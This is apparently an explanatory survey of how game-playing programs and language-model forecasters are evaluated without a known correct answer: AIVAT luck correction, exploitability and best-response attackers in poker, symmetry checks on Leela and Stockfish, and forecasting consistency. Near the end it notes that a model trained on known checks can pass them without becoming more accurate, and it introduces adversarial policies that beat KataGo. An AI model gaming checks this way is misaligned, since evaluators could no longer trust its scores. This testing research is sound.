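Developers of poker programs measured how much their programs won on average, after removing as much luck as they could from the results. They also calculated how much a program would lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. They couldn't grade a program one move at a time, because the best action depends on hidden cards and often involves choosing randomly among several actions.

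Most of this work used two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in later betting rounds. In the limit version every bet has a fixed size, while in the no-limit version players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand one player must bet a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half of it. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb when betting the big blind and 500 when betting half of it, an average of 750. Professionals regard 50 mbb per hand as a good margin.

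### How luck hides the better player

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a no-limit program play a million hands against itself. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13,000 mbb. With that much luck, a match needs about 270,000 hands, or (2 × 13,000 / 50)², before an average margin of 50 mbb per hand equals two standard errors.

Few people will play that many hands. In 2015, four professionals spent seven days playing 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico. They won by 91 mbb, which professionals consider a huge margin. But the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, because the standard deviation above gives a standard error of 13,000/√80,000, or 46 mbb.

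One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play each deal twice, with the players swapping cards and positions. If both play the cards the same way, their results cancel, as Fishtest's paired openings cancel an advantage for White. A person would remember the cards, so a match against people needs two people, each playing one copy of the deal.

Duplicate deals remove less luck when the players act differently, because one may fold early while the other stays in to see all the public cards. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, combined duplicate deals with another correction and reduced their margins of error by only about 20 percent, so they needed roughly a third fewer hands for the same precision.

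### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), estimates how much each lucky event was worth and subtracts it. Suppose an event could turn out in several ways a, with known probabilities p(a), and u(a) is an estimate of what the program will win after each. If the outcome is a*, AIVAT adds

correction = Σ p(a) u(a) − u(a*)

to the program's winnings. The correction is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck.

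Suppose a program is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and then equally likely to bet or check. The tester estimates that a high card is worth 2 chips and a low card −2. The average is 0, so the correction is −2 for a high card and +2 for a low one. With a high card, the tester estimates 4 chips after a bet and 1 after a check. These average 2.5, so a bet gets a correction of −1.5. With a low card, the estimates are −3 after a bet and −1 after a check. The four combinations of card and action are equally likely.

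| Card | Action | Chips won | Correction for card | Correction for action | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bet | 5 | −2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| High | Check | 1 | −2 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | Bet | −3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Low | Check | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The corrections leave the average at 0.5 chips but reduce the standard deviation from 3.0 to 0.6, so the tester would need about 23 times fewer hands.

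The average stays the same even if the estimates are wrong. If the tester valued a high card at 20 chips, the corrections for the cards would be −11 and +11. They would add noise instead of removing it, but they would still cancel over many hands, so a player can't gain anything by adapting to the estimates.

To remove the luck from an event, AIVAT needs the probability of each possible outcome. The rules give these probabilities for the cards, and the developers can supply them for their own program's random choices. Nobody knows them for a human opponent, so the luck in the opponent's choices remains in the result. The opponent can't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever cards the program held. AIVAT therefore averages over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play them as it did.

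In the million no-limit hands, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68 percent, enough to cut the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. An older method that corrected only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18 percent. AIVAT's reduction depends on how accurate its estimates are. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, AIVAT removed 99.8 percent of the standard deviation when its estimates were nearly exact. It removed between 48 and 75 percent against an opponent that called or raised at random, which the estimates did not fit.

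Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used AIVAT to test DeepStack, their no-limit poker program, against 33 professionals. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack's average win measured by chips won was 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a margin of error of 220. AIVAT gave 486 mbb, with a margin of 40. The margin was smaller because AIVAT used DeepStack's own estimates of what each hand was worth, which reduced the standard deviation by 85 percent.

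AIVAT mattered more for individual players. Martin Sturc, who finished first among the professionals, was 515 mbb ahead in chips after 3,000 hands. His AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70, with a margin of 119. Eleven players completed 3,000 hands, and DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them with AIVAT, compared with only four by chips alone.

The evidence that Pluribus, the six-player program, outplayed professionals depended even more on this correction. Pluribus lost 70 mbb in chips over 10,000 hands against them, but AIVAT estimated that it was 48 mbb ahead, with a standard error of 25 mbb.

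This method can be trusted only if the tester chooses the estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted estimates to the Pluribus hands after they had been played. One set of estimates made every player at the table appear to have won by over 2,000 mbb, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could make any chosen player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical confidence. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct.

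Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. This needed about 27 percent fewer hands than simply counting chips, and 43 percent fewer than the same method without weights, which had done worse than counting chips. They did not have Pluribus's strategy and could correct only for the cards, so full AIVAT remained far more precise.

### Best response and exploitability

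A precise match result still describes only one pairing of players, so it can miss weaknesses that a different opponent would exploit. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses all three equally often. A match between them would reveal no weakness, however long it ran. But an opponent who always plays paper would beat rock half the time and lose to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25 per game.

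A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a particular opponent. Against this player, it is to always play paper. Exploitability measures how much more a player loses to a best response than perfect play would. Perfect play breaks even here, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time.

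The average result of perfect play in hold'em depends on who deals. But the players take turns dealing, so over a pair of hands it is zero. A program's exploitability is therefore

ε = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

where b₁ and b₂ are the amounts a best response wins against it in the two positions. A tester can calculate both from the rules and the program's strategy, without knowing how to play perfectly. This avoids the oracle problem, provided the tester can complete the calculation.

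A simplified poker hand shows how to compute the best counter-strategy. The pot holds 2 chips and the program may bet 2 more. The program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and the opponent's hand beats only the weak one. The program always bets with a strong hand and bluffs with one weak hand in ten. When it bets, the chance that it is bluffing is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. The opponent would risk 2 chips to win 4, so the average result of calling is 0.09 × 4 − 0.91 × 2, or about −1.5 chips. The best counter-strategy is therefore to fold to every bet.

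The program then wins the pot 55 percent of the time, for an average of 1.1 chips. If it bluffed with half of its weak hands, the opponent would do equally well by calling or folding, and the program would average 1.5. Bluffing too rarely therefore lowers its average by 0.4 chips, although no single fold or bet was a visible mistake. In a real game, the calculation starts at the end of the hand and works back through every decision, choosing the best reply for each set of private cards.

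### What the calculation revealed about tournament winners

Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible states. A computer examining three billion a second would need ten years to compute one best response. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reduced this to about a day on 72 processors.

The main speedup came from organising the calculation by the public cards and the bets. The opponent can't tell which of up to 1,326 possible pairs of cards a player holds, so the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the same for all of them. Looking these probabilities up once and reusing them made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made comparing them 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits alike made the game 21.5 times smaller. The rest of the work was split into 24,570 pieces that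 different processors could handle separately.

The researchers then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, and its loss to a best response, both in mbb.

| Program | Against Rockhopper | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | −135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | −141 |
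| GGValuta | −7 | −237 |
| Rockhopper | | −300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | −318 |
| PULPO | −9 | −399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | −422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings against all opponents, even though a best response could win 399 mbb from it. Its developers had accepted weaknesses in return for larger wins against weak programs. Match results and exploitability measure different things. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent who didn't know a program's full strategy could win the amounts in the last column.

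The calculation also exposed a fault in how developers trained these programs. The full game was too large to solve, so they grouped similar cards together and solved the simplified game, hoping that a better solution there would also be better in the real game. As the solution of the simplified game improved, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first but then slowly rose, a form of overfitting. Developers who measured progress only in the simplified game would have missed this.

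A program can also become much more exploitable without doing worse in matches. The 2009 version of Hyperborean was exploitable for 441 mbb, up from 267 for the 2008 version, because its developers had solved the game in separate fragments that did not fit together properly. Yet the 2009 version lost slightly less against a nearly perfect opponent, 19 mbb instead of 23.

A program that computes a best response can have bugs. Johanson and colleagues checked theirs on a player who always raises, and their result of 3,698 mbb matched a figure that a poker forum member had worked out independently in 2007.

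### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

In January 2015 the University of Alberta's poker group announced Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em whose exploitability was only 0.986 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per game. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) called the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means Cepheus has a strategy from the start of each hand but not necessarily the best action in every situation that bad play could produce.

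Cepheus learned by playing against itself. After each pass through the game, it calculated how much better each possible action would have done than its current strategy. On the next pass, it chose actions in proportion to these differences, called regrets. It set negative regrets to zero, so an action that had looked bad could return as soon as it became useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and made 1,579 passes through the entire game.

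The word "essentially" has a statistical meaning. In the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling, who led the work, asks readers to imagine somebody playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. One hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so luck would hide any average gain smaller than

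1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1 mbb

Here 1.64 is the number of standard errors that gives 95 percent confidence. Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy and never made a mistake would have at least a one-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. The threshold is arbitrary, and a computer could play more hands than a person. But the remaining error is about a fiftieth of the win rate a professional aims for, and the calculation covers every possible opponent.

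The Cepheus calculation also gave limits on the dealer's average win under perfect play. The dealer can guarantee at least 87.7 mbb, and the other player can hold the win to at most 89.7 mbb.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) published an extended version of the paper, under the same title, with results from people who had played Cepheus online. The players with the best results were probably the luckiest, so the researchers divided each regular player's hands into two sets, ranked the players by one set and measured their results in the other. Cepheus beat the top fifth by 87 mbb and the bottom fifth by 225 mbb.

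### A simple attacker for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling therefore built local best response, an attacker that looks only one action ahead. It has access to the program's strategy but not its cards. At the start of a hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of cards the program could hold, excluding pairs that contain a card it can see. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would act that way with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

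The attacker then calculates w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again. It values a call at

w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

just as in the bluffing example. For each bet it considers, it also allows for the chance that the program will fold. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Even this simple attacker won over 3,180 mbb from each of the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, including those that had finished second and third in 2016. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs in the 2016 competition had all finished within 24 mbb of one another in their matches.

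Most of the programs' losses came from grouping cards together. The attacker still won about as much when it used only bets that the programs' simplified games included. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program whose simplified game distinguished all the cards but included only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The attacker lost to this program when it used the same four actions but won 2,403 mbb when it used other bet sizes, because the program had to treat each of them as one of the actions in its simplified game.

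Moravčík and colleagues ran the same test on DeepStack, which has no simplified strategy for the whole game. It works out a new strategy for the current situation at each decision, so unusual bets do not cause the same errors. The table shows the attacker's winnings in mbb when it could only fold or call, and in its most successful setting.

| Program | Fold or call only | Most successful setting |
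|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 3,302 |
| All cards, four actions | −424 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

The attacker lost heavily to DeepStack in all four settings the researchers tried. One setting focused on the betting after the first three public cards, where DeepStack relied most on its neural network's estimates.

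### Why a failed attack proves little

An attacker's average winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response. If the attacker wins 3,000 mbb, the program's exploitability is at least 3,000 mbb. If it wins nothing, the tester learns only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every program.

In Lisý and Bowling's tests, the attacker lost 536 mbb when it was limited to the same four actions as the program that distinguished all the cards. A full best response limited to those actions won 90 mbb. A tester who had only the attacker's result would have missed the program's weakness.

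Local best response can also do worse when it has more choices. Against a player who always calls, the best response is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything whenever winning is more likely than losing, which gains about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won only 34 because it bets as soon as its chances look good. When the researchers made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49. They had to try several such restrictions on it against each program, and a different one might have revealed more.

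DeepStack's result is therefore good evidence that it lacks the faults of the earlier programs, but does not show how exploitable the program is. Its developers had proved that their method comes arbitrarily close to equilibrium if its estimates are accurate and it calculates long enough. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, a shortcut the proof does not cover.

### Training the attacker

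*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed attacker with one that learns. If the program under test doesn't change, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. The researchers built the attacker from a neural network and a search like AlphaZero's, but rewarded it only for beating that one program. In games with hidden cards, the search used the program's strategy to work out which cards the program was likely to hold.

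In two small games where the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, their attacker found between 86 and nearly 100 percent of it. In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, the attacker found 99 percent against a player who acted at random, compared with 65 percent for local best response. Against a player who always called, the attacker found 69 percent and local best response found 99, because local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which was exactly right for that opponent.

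The chess results show that a failed attack can be misleading. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero and attacked versions saved at different stages of training. Their attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers think the attacker never beat the later versions by chance and so had no wins to learn from. Yet their chess program could not beat Stockfish above level 5 on its 0-to-20 scale of playing strength, and stronger settings of Stockfish could already beat it.

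In Go, the attacker learned to beat a copy of AlphaZero almost every time, even when the program used search. More search only made the attack take longer to learn. But the wins depended on computer scoring. The program passed while hopeless enemy stones were still on the board, and the scoring code counted them as alive. Human players would have removed those stones and given the program the win. Passing too early was a fault under the rules the program was playing by, but it isn't evidence that the program misjudged ordinary Go positions.

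Learning an attack also takes a lot of computing power. The large experiments used 68 specialised chips for a day. In Leduc hold'em, training an attacker took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. Timbers and colleagues therefore recommend the exact calculation wherever it is possible.

Exploitability is also less informative in chess and Go. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it in every game. A strong program with one such weakness is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to win.

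### Recent work on larger games

Researchers still calculate exploitability exactly in small games and approximate it in large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) introduced a free software library that calculates it exactly in five benchmark games. The running time grows in proportion to the number of situations a player can distinguish. This is efficient, but no-limit hold'em has far too many such situations for the calculation to be feasible.

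Exact calculations in small games can also separate causes of error. In *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025), a program learned its own simplified version of a game. The researchers solved that version by Cepheus's method and measured how exploitable the solution was in the original game. Any large remaining weakness must have come from the simplification. In a bidding game called Oshi-Zumo, the program could group many private situations together without losing anything.

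The same test now applies to algorithms that AI models invent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exact best responses because matches against fixed opponents can favour a program that exploits their quirks but is itself easy to beat.

Exploitability means much less in games with more than two players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally defined it only for two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses. With more players, they can still calculate how much any one player would gain by changing strategy alone. But a program playing its part of an equilibrium may lose if two opponents both change strategy, even if they don't cooperate. In six-player poker, even an exact calculation of this kind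 would not have given Pluribus the guarantee that Cepheus has.

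## Consistency checks that need no correct answer

A tester can sometimes prove that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer, by asking it two questions whose answers must agree. For example, if an engine evaluates a chess position as winning and its colour-reversed mirror image as equal, at least one evaluation is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea in a general form. Suppose that whenever some questions are related by P, their correct answers must be related by Q. A program f is then consistent if

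P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the mirror example, P means that one position mirrors the other, and Q means that their values are equal. A single case where P holds but Q does not proves an error.

A consistency check must use a relation that holds exactly, or the tester will report errors that don't exist. Reflecting a chess position from left to right preserves its value only if neither player can still castle, because the king does not start in the middle of the row. Rotating the board by 90 degrees also requires that there are no pawns on the board, since pawns move in only one direction.

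### Mirrored positions as a debugging tool

Chess programmers used this check long before researchers studied it. In sje's discussion *Position flipping*, Robert Hyatt describes a command in his engine Crafty that scores a position without search, then scores it with the colours exchanged, with left and right exchanged, and with both changes. All four scores must match. Another contributor flipped 17,000 positions and found three more bugs in his evaluation code. But Marco Costalba, a Stockfish developer, wanted to remove Stockfish's flip command because he had not used it in years.

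A Komodo developer describes one such bug in tissatussa's discussion *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*. Komodo's evaluation counted attacks that a rook or queen makes through a pawn in front of it. In one position, a queen, a bishop and a rook stood in a line behind a pawn. The code looked at only one of the two attackers, and the orientation of the board determined which. It counted the attack if it found the queen first, but not if it found the rook first, because the bishop blocked the rook. The developer fixed the bug but said that such fixes rarely gain much Elo.

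The same discussion began with a user who noticed that Stockfish scored a position differently after he reversed the colours. Other contributors scored both positions without search and got identical results, so the difference came from the search. An engine lists its moves in a different order on a flipped board, and it searches moves near the end of the list less deeply. A mismatch after a search is therefore weaker evidence of a bug than a mismatch in the evaluation alone.

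### Four relations tested on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four relations. Exchanging the two sides' positions should not change the value for the player to move, and neither should rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result. Playing the engine's recommended move should not change it either, since the engine's evaluation is supposed to assume good play. The researchers ignored the small changes that occur naturally as a game nears its end.

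For three of the relations, the researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Board rotations and reflections required positions without pawns, which are rare in such middlegames, so for these they generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side. Leela used 400 visits per evaluation. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount on Leela's scale from −1 to +1.

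| Relation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but the last column still includes about 180 rotated or reflected boards and 120 recommended moves. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the blunder gave White a chance to mate.

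The rows are not directly comparable. For the rotations and reflections, the researchers compared several versions of each board and recorded the largest difference, which raises the rate. Those boards were also random and unlike most positions in Leela's training games. The low rate for exchanged sides probably reflects Leela's design. Its network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its colour-reversed image produce almost identical input, and comparing them reveals little.

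More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 percent of recommended moves with a single visit, 0.2 percent with 400 visits, and 0.03 percent with 3,200. Depending on the threshold, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so halving the failures takes between two and four times as much search.

The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to search for failures. It started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and kept those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. In tests of 50,000 boards with Leela using 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05 percent of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them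 in 0.2 to 0.5 percent. One run also found a difference greater than 1, which random sampling never did at that setting. Failures that are rare among random positions may therefore still be easy to find with a targeted search.

### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez and colleagues ran similar checks on Stockfish 15 with more than 40,000 positions. They also tested whether replacing a player's piece with a stronger one ever lowered that player's evaluation. They reported deviations for every relation and concluded that their method could identify problems in the best chess engine available. But they limited the search to 10 plies, and their positions included random arrangements, endgames and mate puzzles as well as positions from real games.

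Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code and got nearly the same results. When they swapped the two sides, 10.5 percent of the positions had evaluations that differed both by more than a pawn and by a large proportion. That figure fell to about 1 percent when they used only the positions from real games, even at depth 10. With 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess and a depth of 20, reflecting the board almost never changed the evaluation by more than 0.3 of a pawn.

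The large reductions in violations from deeper search came on realistic positions. On the original mixture of positions, searching deeper increased violations by about 7 percentage points on average when the sides were exchanged, the opposite of what Martin and colleagues had expected. When the board in those positions was reflected from left to right or along a diagonal, deeper search reduced violations by only about 2 points.

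They also report that every position has a depth beyond which the violations stop. They base this on a sample of 200 realistic positions, each searched for up to 15 minutes. The result is encouraging, but it can't rule out violations in longer searches. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, the two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored version. The evaluations agreed again from depth 25 to 30, where the test ended.

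To find the cause, the researchers modified Stockfish so that it listed the moves in matching order in both versions of a position. At depth 10 this removed 95 percent of the differences in random positions and 64 percent of those in positions from Lichess. They concluded that the inconsistencies resulted from how the search works and were not a bug. Making the order match would slow the engine down without making it play better.

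The evidence for this explanation is weaker at greater depth. At depth 20, matching the order eliminated only 10 percent of the differences in random positions and 5 percent in positions from Lichess, though it made about half of them small. In 0.4 percent of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate in one version and missed it in the other. Matching the order fixed about 60 percent of these cases, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

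An experiment by Fluri and colleagues supports the view that the amount of search matters most. They compared Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network and with its older handmade evaluation, giving each version enough search to play as well as Leela did with 400 visits. The network version needed 81,000 positions per search and the handmade one 4.1 million. Exchanging the sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.9 percent of positions with the network version, but in only 0.2 percent with the handmade one. When the handmade version was also limited to 81,000 positions, its evaluation changed by that much in 1.0 percent of positions, so it had been more consistent because of its extra search rather than a better evaluation.

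### When an inconsistency is a fault

If an evaluation is meant to treat both sides alike, any difference in score between a position and its mirror image is a bug, even if fixing it gains no Elo. A search of limited depth only estimates a position's value, and two estimates of the same value often differ. When they do, at least one is wrong, but the program may still be working as intended.

An inconsistency matters more if it persists at the search depth people normally use. Martin and colleagues interviewed four strong players, two of them grandmasters, and all four said that a depth of 10 was not enough for any purpose. Some used a depth of about 30 for serious analysis. By that standard, users would not encounter most of the inconsistencies that Méndez and colleagues reported.

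The size of a mismatch is by itself a poor guide to how serious the error is. One player said that 0.3 of a pawn can be significant in a quiet position, while in a chaotic one even a loss of five pawns can be acceptable. A more useful test is whether the error changes the engine's move. An engine that rates a position as winning and its mirror image as even more winning will probably win both. Leela's rook move was a real fault, because the consistency check exposed a blunder that Leela would have played at that setting. Martin and colleagues measured only evaluations, so their results don't show how often an inconsistency in Stockfish leads to a worse move.

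### Forecasts and legal judgments

Consistency checks also apply outside games. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A tester can check this years before anyone knows the result.

Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to answer 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to one, and rewording a question was not supposed to change the answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. The last check was Bayes' rule:

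P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A)

Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantity that moves one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

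GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule. The high rates in the last row come partly from the scoring, which used the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation. A gap of 4 percentage points therefore counted as a strong inconsistency, compared with 20 for an event and its opposite. The threshold was the same for both models, so the small improvement between them is better evidence that this check is hard.

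Random variation explained little of this. When the researchers asked the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it. They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations on opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

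For legal judgments, the researchers trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and tested it on 500 cases. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7 percent of its "violation" predictions. As with the chess boards, a targeted search found far more failures than random changes did.

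GPT-3.5-turbo also decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on their criminal records. The researchers gave it ten altered versions of each record, some clearly better and some clearly worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In each of these cases, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if we don't know which. The model may have been more consistent here than in forecasting because each record contained only a few facts and a simple rule could cover most cases.

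### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

A single violation proves an error, but comparing forecasters requires a measure of how inconsistent each one is. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used arbitrage, the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A gambler trades in a market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities. Anyone who moves a probability from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] dollars if it doesn't. The gambler moves both parties to 50 percent, which loses 18 cents on the party that wins and gains 22 cents on the party that loses, for a profit of about 4 cents whichever party wins.

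For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

The profit is zero when p and q add up to one. Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent give a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by 10 points, but they give a profit of 0.057. The measure penalises them more because a small error matters more when a forecast is close to certain. It also puts all ten of the researchers' checks on the same scale.

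The researchers tested eight language models, most of them both with and without written reasoning, on questions that had already been resolved, so that they could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between arbitrage profits and Brier scores, where 1 would be perfect.

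| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A and B" compared with "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, which requires P(A) · P(B | A) to equal P(A and B), was the best guide to accuracy. Some others barely predicted it, and on the news questions, models that were more consistent about opposites tended to be less accurate. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. With so few models, the differences between individual checks could also be partly due to chance.

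Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that asked itself related questions and replaced its answers with the gambler's corrected probabilities. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues warn in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) that simply adjusting forecasts until they are consistent can make them less accurate. They improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them.

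Training a model to forecast better can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to a small model before and after such training. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistent forecasts fell by 15 percent overall, although its forecasts for opposite outcomes became less consistent.

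Researchers disagree about how serious the problem still is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle simple structures, such as events that can't both happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock market forecasts, found that betting against the models often guaranteed a profit. These profits were often sizable, and they were larger for questions with richer logical connections. The two findings are compatible if models handle simple relations well but not complex ones. Yuan and colleagues describe inconsistency as a critical limitation of forecasting systems that now compete with human experts.

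### Consistent and wrong

An engine that rates every position as equal is useless for choosing a move, but it passes every symmetry test. It also passes the tests with forced and recommended moves, because its evaluation never changes. Replacing a rook with a queen doesn't reveal the problem either, because that test requires only that the evaluation not get worse.

A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the checks on rewording and opposites but fails the conditional check. It gives 50 percent for both events happening together, when its other answers imply 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). A check that connects several quantities is harder to pass with uninformative answers, which may be one reason the conditional check tracked accuracy so well.

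Testers can easily catch such a useless program in other ways, because the engine would lose its matches and the forecaster would have a poor Brier score once the events resolved. A strong engine that makes consistent errors is a more serious problem. If it wrongly evaluates a fortress as breakable, it will probably make the same mistake in the mirror-image position, and the two evaluations will agree. Chinook's endgame database passed its own consistency tests while it contained thousands of wrong results.

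Training a model to pass known checks makes this problem worse, because the model can learn to pass them without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest training the model against an opponent that looks for new questions on which the model will give conflicting answers.

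## Training opponents to beat Go programs

An opponent who knows about a program's mistake can exploit it to win, even if the mistake passes every consistency check. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to find such mistakes in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker, called an adversarial policy, learned to beat one particular program rather than to play well in general. Amateurs could easily beat the best attacker, but it won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any person.

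### Training against a frozen opponent

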